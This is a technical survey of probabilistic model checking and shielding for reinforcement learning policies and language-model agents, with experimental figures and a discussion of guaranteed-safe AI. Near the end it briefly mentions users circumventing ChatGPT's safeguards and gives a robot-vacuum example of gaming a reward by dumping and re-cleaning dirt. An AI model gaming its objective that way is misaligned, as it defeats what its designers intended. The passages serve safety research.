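Much of the difficulty so far comes from asking for the best policy, or for a bound that covers every policy. A user who has already trained a network and intends to deploy exactly that network only needs to model check that one policy. The correctness of the check does not depend on how the policy was trained, so a poorly chosen discount factor or a badly fitted value function can produce a bad policy but not a false guarantee. If the policy fails the check, the user can train another.

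### Querying the network at every reachable state

When the environment is a finite MDP and the policy has no memory, the check can be exact. *COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) describes a tool of the same name that builds the policy's induced Markov chain step by step. Starting in the initial state, the tool queries the network for an action and adds that action's possible successors. It repeats this in each new state until it finds no more, then passes the finished chain to Storm. For the junction robot, the chain has 3 states if the network always goes fast, 21 (every state except the crash) if it always goes slow, and 1 if it always waits.

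The tool doesn't use the network's internal structure, so extra layers only make each query slower. The table shows some of Gross and colleagues' tests, which they ran on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. Each model cell lists the number of states, then the number of transitions.

| Task | Full MDP | Chain | Quantity | Result | Build | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17; 152 | 14; 34 | probability of falling into the water | 0.18 | 0.25 s | 0 s |
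| Taxi | 8,576; 39,608 | 252; 507 | probability of running out of fuel | 0 | 4.8 s | 0 s |
| James Bond (Atari) | 172,032; 3.2 million | 159,744; 1.1 million | probability that the game ends within 15 steps | 0.23 | 1,997 s | 0.3 s |
| Collision, 10 × 10 | 1.08 million; 119 million | 1.00 million; 29 million | expected steps until a collision | 471 | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision, 11 × 11 | 1.89 million; 212 million | 1.77 million; 52 million | expected steps until a collision | 546 | 3,909 s | 314 s |
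| Collision, 12 × 12 | 3.15 million; 360 million | 2.99 million; 89 million | expected steps until a collision | failed | 6,619 s | failed |

On the 10-by-10 collision task, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could check the Markov chain induced by the policy. Fixing the policy removed three quarters of the transitions but hardly any states, because the obstacles move at random and almost every position eventually occurs. The taxi's chain has only 3% of the states, since a taxi following one route never visits most of the map. Building the chain always took much longer than checking it.

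In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses a 4-by-4 grid of ice with four holes to reach a goal, and slips sideways two times out of three. The network's risk of failure is 0.18, but we cannot tell from the chain alone whether another policy would do better. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, reports that the maximal probability of reaching the goal on this grid is 0.822, so the network is about as good as any policy can be.

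### Policies that choose at random

Many learning algorithms train a network that outputs a probability for each action and then draws one. COOL-MC first handled such networks by taking only the likeliest action in each state. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, instead include every action and weight it by its probability:

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s, a),

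where π(a | s) is the probability that the network picks action a in state s, and the sum runs over all actions.

The two methods can give probabilities as far apart as 0 and 1. Suppose the delivery robot's network gives slow a probability of 0.98 and fast a probability of 0.02. Taking only the likeliest action gives a crash probability of 0. In the true chain, the robot crashes with probability 0.002 on each trip, so it eventually crashes with probability 1. Gross and Spieker found the same contrast on a model of the Atari game Crazy Climber, where the likeliest actions gave a collision probability of 0 and the actual policy gave 1. In their other three tests, the two methods agreed.

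The exact version is slow. A network of this kind usually gives every action at least a small probability, so the chain can reach every state that any policy can reach. In all four tests it had as many states as the full MDP. On an avoidance task with 15,625 states, building and checking the chain took 1,325 seconds and gave a 0.84 probability of colliding within 100 steps. Analysing the full MDP took 2 seconds but gave 1.0, which is the worst case over all policies and does not show how likely this one is to collide.

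### What the exact method requires

To model check a trained policy, someone has to write a model of the environment. COOL-MC can train a network in one simulator and check it against a separate model in PRISM's language, but it does not test whether the simulator and the model agree. If they differ, the result holds for the model but may be wrong for the simulator.

The policy must also choose its action from the current state alone. In principle, a finite memory can be added to the state, as the automaton's mode is in a product model. But a recurrent network's memory is a list of decimal numbers that rarely repeats, so exploring the model would keep producing new states.

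A model checking result applies only to the network weights that were checked, and many networks change after release. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) notes that an observer cannot distinguish two policies that induce the same Markov chain. If a retrained network picks the same action as before in every state of the old chain, it induces the same chain and the old result still holds, whatever the network does in other states. If it picks a different action in even one state of the old chain, a new check is necessary because the network may reach states that the old check didn't cover.

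*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) uses the chain to examine treatment policies on an MDP small enough for PRISM or Storm to analyse directly. COOL-MC automatically added clinical labels to the numbered states, and it recomputed the survival probability after removing one input feature at a time from the policy. The feature whose removal lowered this probability the most also ranked first in 93.4% of the states in a separate test. The transition probabilities in such a model are estimated from patient records, so errors in them also affect the survival probabilities.

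The same kind of query can be used to check how a policy behaves with worse sensors. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge gives the same reading for levels 8, 9 and 10. The taxi might then take any action that the network would choose at one of those levels. Gross and colleagues leave this choice open, which turns the chain into a small MDP. The minimum and maximum probabilities in this MDP bound the probability of the queried behavior. The fewer levels the gauge lumps together, the closer the two bounds are.

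### Continuous states

An angle or a speed has infinitely many possible values, so no tool can query the network at each of them. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) instead divide the state space into boxes, each of which gives a range for every variable, and bound the probability of failure within a fixed number of steps. The physics is known and deterministic, and randomness comes from faults. In their experiments, each action has a 0.2 probability of accidentally being executed twice.

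The first step is to find out which actions the network picks inside a box. For each action, Bacci and Parker add a final layer whose output is negative exactly when the network picks that action, and compute a lower and an upper bound on this output over the box. If the upper bound is below 0, the network always picks the action there, and if the lower bound is above 0, it never does. Otherwise, they halve the box along its longest side and check each half.

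Next, interval arithmetic moves each piece one step forward, once for the normal outcome and once for the fault, and encloses each result in a new box. A box that overlaps the failure region counts as a failure. The boxes form a finite MDP, in which an action stands for the piece of the box that contains the true state. Nobody controls which piece that is, so the model checker computes the maximal probability of failure over all choices, which is an upper bound for every state in the starting box.

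Large boxes can make this bound useless. Suppose a controller brings a pole 10% closer to upright at every step, so that its tilt x becomes x − 0.1x, and the pole falls if the tilt exceeds 1 in either direction. A pole that starts with a tilt between −0.9 and 0.9 never falls. But interval arithmetic treats the two occurrences of x as unrelated numbers, so a single box from −0.9 to 0.9 grows to ±0.99 after one step and to ±1.089 after two, and the bound on the probability of falling is 1.

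With nine boxes of width 0.2, every range stays within the limits for 23 steps and the bound is 0. But each box widens by 10% per step, and the first ones cross the limit at step 24. Keeping the bound at 0 for 46 steps requires boxes about one-ninth as wide. That means nine times as many boxes for one variable and 6,561 times as many for four.

Bacci and Parker limit this growth by splitting only the starting boxes whose bound is still too high. They tested the method on two standard control tasks, using networks with three layers of 64 neurons and a time limit of 7 steps. The pendulum has two variables and needed about 160,000 abstract states at first and 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting, which revealed more safe starting regions. The analysis took roughly 50 minutes. The cartpole, a pole balanced on a moving cart, has four variables and needed up to 75,000 abstract states and about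 30 minutes.

Seven steps is very short compared with the training runs, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. The method also gives no lower bounds, so a high result may mean that the policy is dangerous or only that the boxes are too large.

If the network chooses actions at random, their probabilities vary within a region. A later method by Bacci and Parker, which Gross and Spieker summarise, bounds these probabilities with intervals and solves the resulting interval MDP. It also replaces boxes with polyhedra, whose slanted sides can follow the reachable states more closely. Gross and Spieker object that such methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons because they must analyse the network's internal calculations.

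Changing how the network is trained can remove this problem. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with Abstract Training*, divide the state space into regions before training and give the network only the region, not the exact state. One query then returns the action probabilities for the whole region. They report tighter upper bounds over longer time limits than the best earlier method. However, the method cannot check a network already trained in the usual way.

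### Checking the network or a replacement

Other methods give up exact probabilities, or the original network, to handle larger problems.

| Method | Result | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Induced chain | probability, up to numerical precision | the original network |
| Boxes or polyhedra | upper bound within a time limit | the original network |
| Deep statistical model checking | estimate with a confidence level | the original network |
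| Predicate abstraction | proof that failure is impossible | the original network |
| Abstract training | upper bound within a time limit | a network trained for the check |
| Decision tree | depends on the tool that checks the tree | the tree |
| Distilled latent model | discounted probability with an error bound | the distilled policy |

In 2020, Timo Gros and colleagues introduced deep statistical model checking, which lets the network make every choice in a formal model and simulates the result. This is ordinary statistical model checking of a fixed policy. On the 12-by-12 collision task, where Storm failed, 26,500 runs are enough to estimate the probability of a collision within 100 steps to within 0.01 at 99% confidence. Those runs take at most 2.65 million queries. Building the chain took almost 3 million, so simulation saves few queries, but it does not have to hold 89 million transitions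 in memory. Like all sampling methods, it needs very many runs when failures are rare.

Predicate abstraction groups states by the answers to a few yes/no questions. For a taxi, these might be "is a passenger on board?" and "is there fuel for at least four moves?", which give four abstract states. Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) applied the idea to neural policies. A logic solver determines whether the network's chosen action leads from at least one state in a given group to a state in another. If no sequence of such steps leads from the permitted starting states to an unsafe group, the network is safe from all those starting states. If there is such a sequence, it may exist only because the groups are too coarse, in which case the user has to add questions.

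Each of these solver calls has to analyze the whole network, so the method is limited to small networks. It also ignores probabilities, so a network that crashes once in a billion runs fails the test just as one that crashes often does.

A decision tree is much easier to analyse than a network because it divides the state space into boxes with a known action in each. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to imitate neural policies and verified the trees. The user has to deploy the tree, since the proof does not apply to the network even if the tree imitates it closely. For example, a tree can agree with the junction robot's network in 21 of 22 states and still differ at the junction, the only state where the robot has a choice.

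Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) also replace the environment, so nobody has to write a model of it by hand. They train an encoder that assigns each real state to one of finitely many latent states, together with an MDP on the latent states and a simpler policy for it. A model checker can then analyse the latent model. How far its answer may be wrong depends on how well the latent model predicts the next latent state. If it misplaces at most a share λ of the probability at every step, the error D in a discounted reachability value satisfies D ≤ γ(λ + D), and hence

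D ≤ γλ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.001, this error bound is 0.099. In practice λ is an average over the states that the distilled policy visits and is estimated from samples, so the guarantee is PAC. It also relies on discounting, so it does not cover undiscounted reachability, which would need γ = 1.

### Language models as policies

A language model can serve as a policy if a program describes each state to it in words and translates its reply into an action. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb built this into COOL-MC in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025). They fixed the random seed so that the same prompt always produced the same reply, and used a default action when a reply could not be translated into an action.

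On Frozen Lake, four of the five small open models tested fell into the water with a probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a network trained by reinforcement learning. The fifth, Mistral 7B, had a probability of 0, but its chain contained only 4 states, and the shortest route to the frisbee passes through 7. It never fell in because it never got near the frisbee. Checking a second requirement, about reaching the frisbee, would have revealed this.

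Slow replies limit the method more than the size of the state space does. DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, a small model that reasons at length before it answers, needed 15,276 seconds for a chain of 17 states, about 15 minutes per state, and exceeded the five-hour limit on a stock-trading task. The largest chain any of the models completed had 691 states and took 678 seconds. At one second per state, the million-state collision chain would take more than 11 days.

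Each verdict applies only to the combination of language model, prompt wording, reply-reading program and seed that was checked. A user who lets the model sample its replies freely deploys a random policy, and the Crazy Climber result shows how misleading it can be to check a single action per state.

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025), a second paper by the same researchers, models text generation itself as a Markov chain. Each state is a possible text so far, and each transition adds a token (a word or part of a word) with the probability that the language model assigns to it. Because a vocabulary has thousands of tokens, the method follows only the most likely ones, until they cover a chosen share of the probability or reach a maximum number. All other tokens lead to a terminal state.

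One test extended the prompt "The player won because" by five tokens. At each step it followed at most 15 tokens, stopping once their combined probability reached 80%. For the model Mistral-7B, this gave about 255,000 states and took over 13 hours. The probability of a text that leans towards male terms was 0.0365, against 0.0030 for female terms. These numbers are exact for the truncated chain but only lower bounds for the language model. If each of the five steps keeps just 80% of the probability, the chain covers 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the total probability, and the true value for male terms could be as high as 0.71. Counting the terminal states as hits would give a sound upper bound, just as unexplored states keep the upper bound 1 in BRTDP.

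The experiments by Gross avoid querying a language model in every state. The language model only writes and repairs a policy, which takes at most 30 calls per run. Two much larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, received an environment's PRISM code and a requirement, and wrote all the weights of a small neural network as numbers. This is possible because a few neurons can express a simple rule exactly. For whole numbers f and c,

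relu(f − c + 1) − relu(f − c)

equals 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise, where relu replaces negative numbers by 0. Storm then checks the finished network, so it does not matter for the guarantee whether the language model understood the task.

In all 18 runs on three environments, the first network already reached the optimal probability. Gross also measured the share of states in which each network chose an optimal action, but this was a poor guide to the network's performance. Two networks for a taxi with two jobs chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states, yet completed both jobs with probability 1, because their mistakes were in states that did not affect the outcome.

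The reverse happened with a stricter requirement, under which the taxi had to complete both jobs and, until then, never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel. One network satisfied this requirement with probability 1. A repair step that corrected individual actions raised the network's share of optimal actions from 38% to 98.4% but lowered the probability of satisfying the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm restored that probability to 1. When Gross gave a third job to six networks written for two jobs, four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0, although all six had passed the original check.

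These environments have at most 16,496 states. Storm solved each MDP completely to get the optimal actions and the required thresholds, so it could have supplied an optimal policy without any language model. Gross points out that the benchmarks are public and may have been in the models' training data.

Agents that carry out longer plans have received less attention. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, includes no study that checks such plans against PCTL requirements as PRISM does. The closest study it includes is ProbGuard, which combines Markov chains with PAC bounds. The survey also mentions AgentGuard, though not as one of its selected studies. AgentGuard learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent is running and applies probabilistic model checking to it. Because the check covers the learned MDP, its result is only as good as that model's predictions of what the agent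 will do next.

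## Can a guarantee hold while the agent is still learning?

A learner may change its policy hundreds of thousands of times, and a model checker's result for one version may be wrong for the next. The learner also has to explore, which means trying actions that currently look worse to find out where they lead. If the junction robot has learned to go slow but still picks one of its three actions at random in 5% of its decisions, it crashes on about 1.7 of every 1,000 trips, although its learned policy without the exploration never crashes.

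Such crashes do little harm in a simulator, but a robot that learns in a real building needs a guarantee that also covers training. Its designer can recheck the policy after every update, prove that every policy the learner might use is safe, or prevent the learner from taking dangerous actions.

### Checking again after every update

Rechecking after every update works if the robot keeps using the last policy that passed until a new one passes. The main obstacle is time. Gross and colleagues needed 4.8 seconds to build the Markov chain for a taxi policy, so checking 100,000 updates would add more than five days. For their 10-by-10 collision task, the same number of checks would take more than ten years. An update that changes no action in the old chain needs no new check, but confirming this takes as many queries as building the chain, and building the chain is the slow part of a check.

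Switching between verified policies during a run can also be unsafe. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot into a left or a right passage. In either one it can walk, which is safe, or sprint, which always ends in a crash. Policy A sprints only on the left and policy B only on the right, so each crashes with probability 0.5. A learner that switches to A whenever it is on the left and to B whenever it is on the right crashes every time. The learner therefore has to wait until the end of a run to update its policy.

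A limit on the risk per run also permits many accidents over a long training period. With a limit of 0.05, a robot may crash an average of 5,000 times in 100,000 runs. Keeping the probability of any crash in those runs below 5% requires a limit of about 0.0000005 per run.

A proof that covers all policies does not need to be rechecked as the agent learns. The maximal crash probability of an MDP also bounds policies that depend on the history of the run, including a learner that updates itself during the run. For the junction robot the maximum is 0.1, so no learner can do worse than that, but a limit of 0.05 cannot be guaranteed for all policies. Few useful models are safe under every policy, so designers usually remove some actions first and prove something about the policies that remain.

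### How a shield works

A shield removes these actions while the agent is running. A simple version works in four steps:

1. The designer writes a safety model, an MDP that contains what matters for safety and leaves out the rewards.
2. A model checker computes, for each state and action, the probability of staying safe if the agent takes this action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards.
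3. The shield compares each action with the safest one in the same state. At a threshold of 0.95, an action passes if its probability is at least 0.95 times the highest.
4. The agent chooses freely among the actions that pass, during training and afterwards.

At the junction, *fast* keeps the robot safe with probability 0.9. *Slow* does so with probability 1, and so does *wait*, because the robot can still go slow later. The shield blocks *fast* and allows the other two, so the robot cannot crash however it explores.

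The robot may also never arrive, since waiting forever is as safe as taking the corridor. A reward for arriving normally prevents this. At γ = 0.99, the best policy is to take the short cut without the shield and to go slow with it. But if the corridor is closed, the shield allows only *wait*, and the robot stays at the junction forever.

The numbers in step 2 must not underestimate the risk. Ordinary value iteration gives almost 0 for the robot stuck in sand, so a shield that relied on it could let a robot drive into the sand. Using the upper bound from interval iteration prevents this.

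### Shields that allow no risk

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning for requirements that the agent must never violate. The safety model lists the possible outcomes of each action without assigning them probabilities. The shield allows an action only if the agent can stay safe afterwards whatever the environment does.

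One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, while 0 to 1 litre per second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, so opening it can add up to 6 litres before the controller may close it again. To prevent an overflow, the shield blocks opening the valve at any level above 93 litres. The learner's task is to save heating energy, which is not part of the safety model.

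A shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the learner's choice when that choice is unsafe. Replacement also works for an agent that has finished training. With replacement, the learner may never learn to avoid the unsafe action, so the shield has to stay in place after training. The shield and the environment together form another MDP, so a learning algorithm that converges on every MDP also converges on this one if it can observe the shield's state.

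Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on two grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the water tank. No shielded agent violated its requirement. The unshielded car was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one and learned faster. In Seaquest, the shield made no difference to the score. In the larger grid world, the only variant to find the best path was one whose learner proposed three actions in order of preference and received no penalty when the shield rejected the first. Computing a shield took at most 2 seconds for the grids, the car and the tank.

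### Shields that allow some risk

In many environments every action carries some risk, so a shield that allowed no risk would block them all. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore judged each action relative to the safest one available. Their formula uses probabilities of failure, not of staying safe, and allows an action if δ times its failure probability is no higher than the lowest failure probability in that state. For *fast*, the condition is δ · 0.1 ≤ 0, so their shield blocks the short cut for every δ above 0. The choice of δ matters only in states where every action carries some risk.

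The shield was tested on Pac-Man, where the agent must eat all the dots in a maze without being caught by ghosts. The model checker Storm computed the risk of capture within the next 10 steps. The table gives averages over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Time to compute shield | Score without shield | Score with shield | Won without shield | Won with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 584 s | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
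| 17 × 6 | 2 | 1,072 s | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 3,681 s | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 19,941 s | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

A game ends when Pac-Man has eaten every dot or a ghost has caught him. With one ghost, the shield reduced captures from 96% of games to 16%. With four ghosts, they caught him in every game even with the shield, though he ate far more dots first than he did without it. Jansen and colleagues explain that a shield that looks 10 steps ahead cannot keep several ghosts from surrounding him. They also computed the risk from each ghost separately and combined the results, which can understate the danger when escaping one ghost leads Pac-Man toward another.

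In a second test, a forklift shared a warehouse with other vehicles. Without a shield, it completed 16% of its runs, with an average score of −186. Shielding the eight crossings nearest the exit raised the completion rate to 71% and the average score to 420.

If an agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold until the agent moves again. In the simple version above, lowering it from 0.95 to 0.9 would let the junction robot move when its corridor is closed. It would also allow a 10% risk of a crash, without anyone having decided that arriving is worth that risk.

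### Bounding the risk of a whole run

A safety threshold for each decision does not limit the total risk. Suppose a robot passes 20 junctions, each with a short cut that has a 4% crash risk. A threshold of 0.95 allows every short cut, because the robot would still have a 96% chance of avoiding a crash if it acted safely afterwards. A robot that takes all 20 has a 56% chance of crashing.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, looked for shields that keep the total below a limit. They proved that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can enforce the limit and also leave every safe policy alone. The robot with the two passages shows why. With a limit of 0.5, policies A and B are both acceptable, so the shield would have to allow sprinting on the left and sprinting on the right. Each run covers only one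 side, so the shield can't base its decision on what the robot would have done on the other. It would therefore also allow the policy that sprints on both sides and always crashes. With a limit of 0, the shields of Alshiekh and colleagues both enforce the limit and leave every safe policy alone.

A safe shield must fix in advance where the agent may take risks. The online shield of Heck and colleagues starts by allowing only the safest actions, and blocks a riskier choice the first time the agent proposes it. After the run, a program adds that choice and the history that led to it to a trial list, then computes the crash probability of the worst policy the longer list would permit. If this probability is within the limit, the shield allows the choice from the next run on. Verification therefore happens inside the training loop, but it checks the shield, which is much easier to analyse than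 the learner's network.

The shield also takes into account the probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. With a limit of 0.05, it can let the junction robot toss a fair coin between *fast* and *slow*. If the robot tosses between *fast* and *wait* instead, it may soon be back at the junction, about to toss again. The shield then needs a record that the first toss used up the entire 0.05.

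The table below covers the tested agents that were trained for reward alone, with a limit of 0.2. Each cell gives the probability of failure, then the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The relative shield here limits the difference between an action's risk and the safest action's risk, not their ratio.

| Model | States | No shield | Shield that allows no risk | Relative shield | Online shield |
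|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 15 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% |
| Power management | 797 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.062; 87% |
| Drone delivery | 1,859 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% |
| Drone delivery, larger | 87,000 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.197; 73% |

The relative shield exceeded the limit on two of the four models, where it blocked nothing. The online shield stayed within the limit on all four, and on three of them it allowed far more choices than the shield without risk. It handled at least 700 decisions per second. Heck and colleagues did not measure reward, and the share of allowed choices is only a rough substitute, since a shield that blocks only one action may block the one that matters for reward.

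When the agent acted at random on the smaller drone model, however, the online shield allowed 72% of its choices, no more than the shield without risk did. Such an agent rarely repeats a long history, so the choices on the list seldom come up again. A learner behaves similarly at the start of training. A shield that ignored the history allowed the random agent 81% of its choices, but on other models it was much stricter than the online shield.

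Another approach includes the agent's remaining risk budget in the state. With each action, the agent assigns a budget to every possible next state, and the average of these budgets may not exceed its current one. *ProSh* (2025) uses such a budget without a model of the environment, and estimates the lowest achievable risk with a learned function. Its guarantee depends on that function's accuracy. Early in training, when the agent explores the most, the function has learned from the least data. The theory also covers only deterministic environments.

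### Verifying a plan before training starts

*Assured Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Abstract Policies* (Mason, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) restricts the learner with a verified plan instead of testing each action. In the main example, a robot collects flags in a building where cameras watch some of the doorways, and it fails if a camera detects it. The robot should reach the exit with probability at least 0.75 and collect more than two flags on average.

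The full model has 14,976 states. Mason and colleagues wrote a smaller one in which each room or hall is a single place, and a state consists of the place and the flags collected so far. The smaller model has 448 states and about 4 × 10⁹⁹ plans for moving between rooms. They drew 10,000 of these plans at random, checked them with the model checker PRISM, and found that 14 met both requirements. They then trained the robot with one of three such plans, removing every movement that contradicted it. For instance, if the plan never enters room A, the robot cannot step through the door to that room. The robot still has to learn where the flags are and which part of a doorway the cameras cover least.

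Ordinary learning took 20 million episodes, after which the agent reached the exit with probability 0.72, below the requirement, and earned an average reward of 4.01. With a verified plan, 100,000 episodes were enough. Under the most cautious plan, the agent reached the exit with probability 0.90 and earned an average reward of 2.85. Under the boldest, the figures were 0.78 and 4.50, both better than with ordinary learning.

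These figures are for the trained robot. In the small model, the robot crosses each doorway where the camera is least likely to detect it, but it has yet to learn to do this. Crossing in full view triples the risk at every door. Under the boldest plan, a robot that always crossed in full view would reach the exit with a probability below 0.48. Mason and colleagues state that the guarantee requires enough learning to find an optimal policy, so the plan improves exploration but does not make it meet the safety requirement. Using the full-view probabilities in the small model would give a guarantee from the first episode, but it would also rule out more plans, possibly all of them.

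### Does the safety model contain everything that matters?

All of these methods need some model before training starts. Alshiekh and colleagues call this the main downside of shielding and argue that it is unavoidable, because without a model nobody can tell which actions to forbid. They're right, but the guarantee is therefore only as good as the model. If a faulty valve lets 3 litres per second into the water tank, opening it at level 93 can add 9 litres and flood the room. The proof is still valid because it covers only tanks that behave as the model describes.

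A shield built from a wrong safety model can be worse than no shield. Suppose the junction robot's corridor has an icy patch that the safety model omits, and 20% of trips through the corridor end in a crash. The shield blocks the short cut, which has a 10% crash risk, and leaves only the corridor. An unshielded learner would eventually learn that the short cut is safer, but a shielded one cannot try it and so never collects the evidence that the shield is wrong.

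A safety model can be far smaller than a model of the whole task, which makes it easier to write and inspect. Jansen and colleagues put the full Pac-Man model at about 10⁵⁰ states and their safety model at about 10¹². Most of the difference comes from the dots, each of which is either there or eaten. The safety model can omit them because they determine the score but not where the ghosts go. In Seaquest, the shield used only the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers on board, while the learner worked from images of the whole screen.

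Somebody still has to decide what to leave out of the small model. If the ghosts sped up when few dots were left, the model would be wrong near the end of every game. Jansen and colleagues estimated the ghosts' behaviour by observing them in smaller mazes, and the shield treats those estimates as exact. For Seaquest, Alshiekh and colleagues read the depth and oxygen from the simulator's internal state, but a real submarine would rely on sensors, which can fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) addresses noisy sensors by adjusting the probabilities of the agent's actions instead of blocking actions outright.

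A designer can allow for uncertainty by making the model more cautious. If the inflow to the tank might be as high as 4 litres per second, the shield has to forbid opening the valve above level 87 instead of 93. The guarantee then also covers the faulty valve, but the learner loses a little freedom. This works well when the designer knows which quantity is uncertain, but not for hazards nobody has thought of, such as an icy patch.

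When an agent trains in a simulator, software can generate the model for the shield, which avoids the mismatches with the simulator that come from mistakes in writing a model by hand. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the PRISM model from a grid-world environment with a single function call and computes the shield once before training. The model may still differ from the physical system that the simulator imitates.

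The strongest guarantee, a bound on the risk of a whole run, is not yet available with the smallest models, which cover only the safety-relevant part of the MDP. The shields of Heck and colleagues provide this bound but assume that the complete MDP is known, and the largest MDP in their tests had 87,000 states. Heck and colleagues leave the extension to a smaller model to future work because it would require proving how risks in that model relate to risks in the full one.

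## Could these methods verify general-purpose AI agents?

A general-purpose agent, such as a language model that browses the web, runs programs and sends messages, does many kinds of task in environments that nobody has fully modelled. A theorem about it would still have the same form as one about the junction robot: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*). For the junction robot, φ is the MDP with 22 states, and ψ might be P≤0.1 [ F crash ].

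The paper is a research agenda that grew out of a 2015 conference and became the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It describes two ways a verified agent can still do harm. An assumption can be false, as when a safety model leaves out an icy patch, or the requirement can be wrong. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner must clean up as much dirt as possible and can empty its own container. It does best by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. The designer should have required a clean floor instead. No proof can rule out such a mistake, because that would take a separate formal definition of what the designer really wanted.

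Data can fill some gaps in φ, but Russell and colleagues point out that PAC bounds mostly cover unrealistic settings, such as a single learner that observes the full state, and require impractically many samples even there. Ashok and colleagues show that later algorithms need far fewer samples, but their largest test model had 83,153 states and the learner still observed the exact state. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* suggests that engineering standards might be a better route to confidence in large AI systems than formal verification.

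### The case for guaranteed safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three components for obtaining theorems of this form for advanced AI. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect the world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't. Probabilistic model checking fits this description, with an MDP as the world model and a PCTL formula as the specification.

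The argument starts from the claim that testing is not enough. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper also gives an example of what testing can achieve. If a self-driving car drives a million miles without needing a test driver to intervene, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. As with crash-free simulation runs, 95% confidence would take about three million such miles. The result may no longer hold if other drivers start to behave differently around these cars.

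The next premise is that someone can build a good enough world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide, from a learned black-box simulator, through causal models that experts have audited, to models proven to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics. Where the environment is too complex to model by hand, language models could write the world model as a program that people can read and check. The model can list everything a person might do instead of predicting what they will do, but the verifier then has to cover each possibility. In an MDP, people's actions become choices, and the model checker finds the ones that maximise the risk, as it does with an attacker's moves in a model of a security protocol.

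Someone also has to write the specification. This is routine when the requirement is to avoid collisions, but much harder when it is that a chatbot never give harmful advice. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest logical formulas in which neural networks recognise hard-to-define concepts. They acknowledge that a measure which tracks harm well in ordinary situations may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it.

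Finally, the verifier has to handle models of this size. Dalrymple sees interval MDPs as part of the answer, because dividing a continuous system into finitely many cells can give a sound bound in finite time, though the bound may be too loose to justify using the AI. He does not expect existing model checkers to scale well. Instead, he wants AI to help search for proofs, which could combine many kinds of argument rather than rely on one huge abstraction. The search can use untrusted methods because a small trusted program can check the result, as with certificates. He thinks the hardest part is designing a language in which people can build large world models from smaller ones.

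Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers to the objection that the world is too complex to model. One is that the model can state its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its requirement for n steps in the model also meets it in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Errors build up here as they did for neural world models. Keeping the probability at 99% over a million steps requires a per-step ε of about 10⁻⁸, and that value needs justification.

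Another answer is that accurate world models must be possible, because an AI dangerous enough to carry out complicated plans reliably must predict the world well. But planning needs less than a safety proof does. A burglar only has to find one open window, while a proof that the house is secure has to cover every way in. With partial exploration, too, finding a crash was easier than ruling one out.

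### Objections and replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers verified properties of its onboard software, but their proof did not cover the landing. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions. He considers biology even harder to verify. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes of one very simple cell's life, while a human body has around 36 trillion cells.

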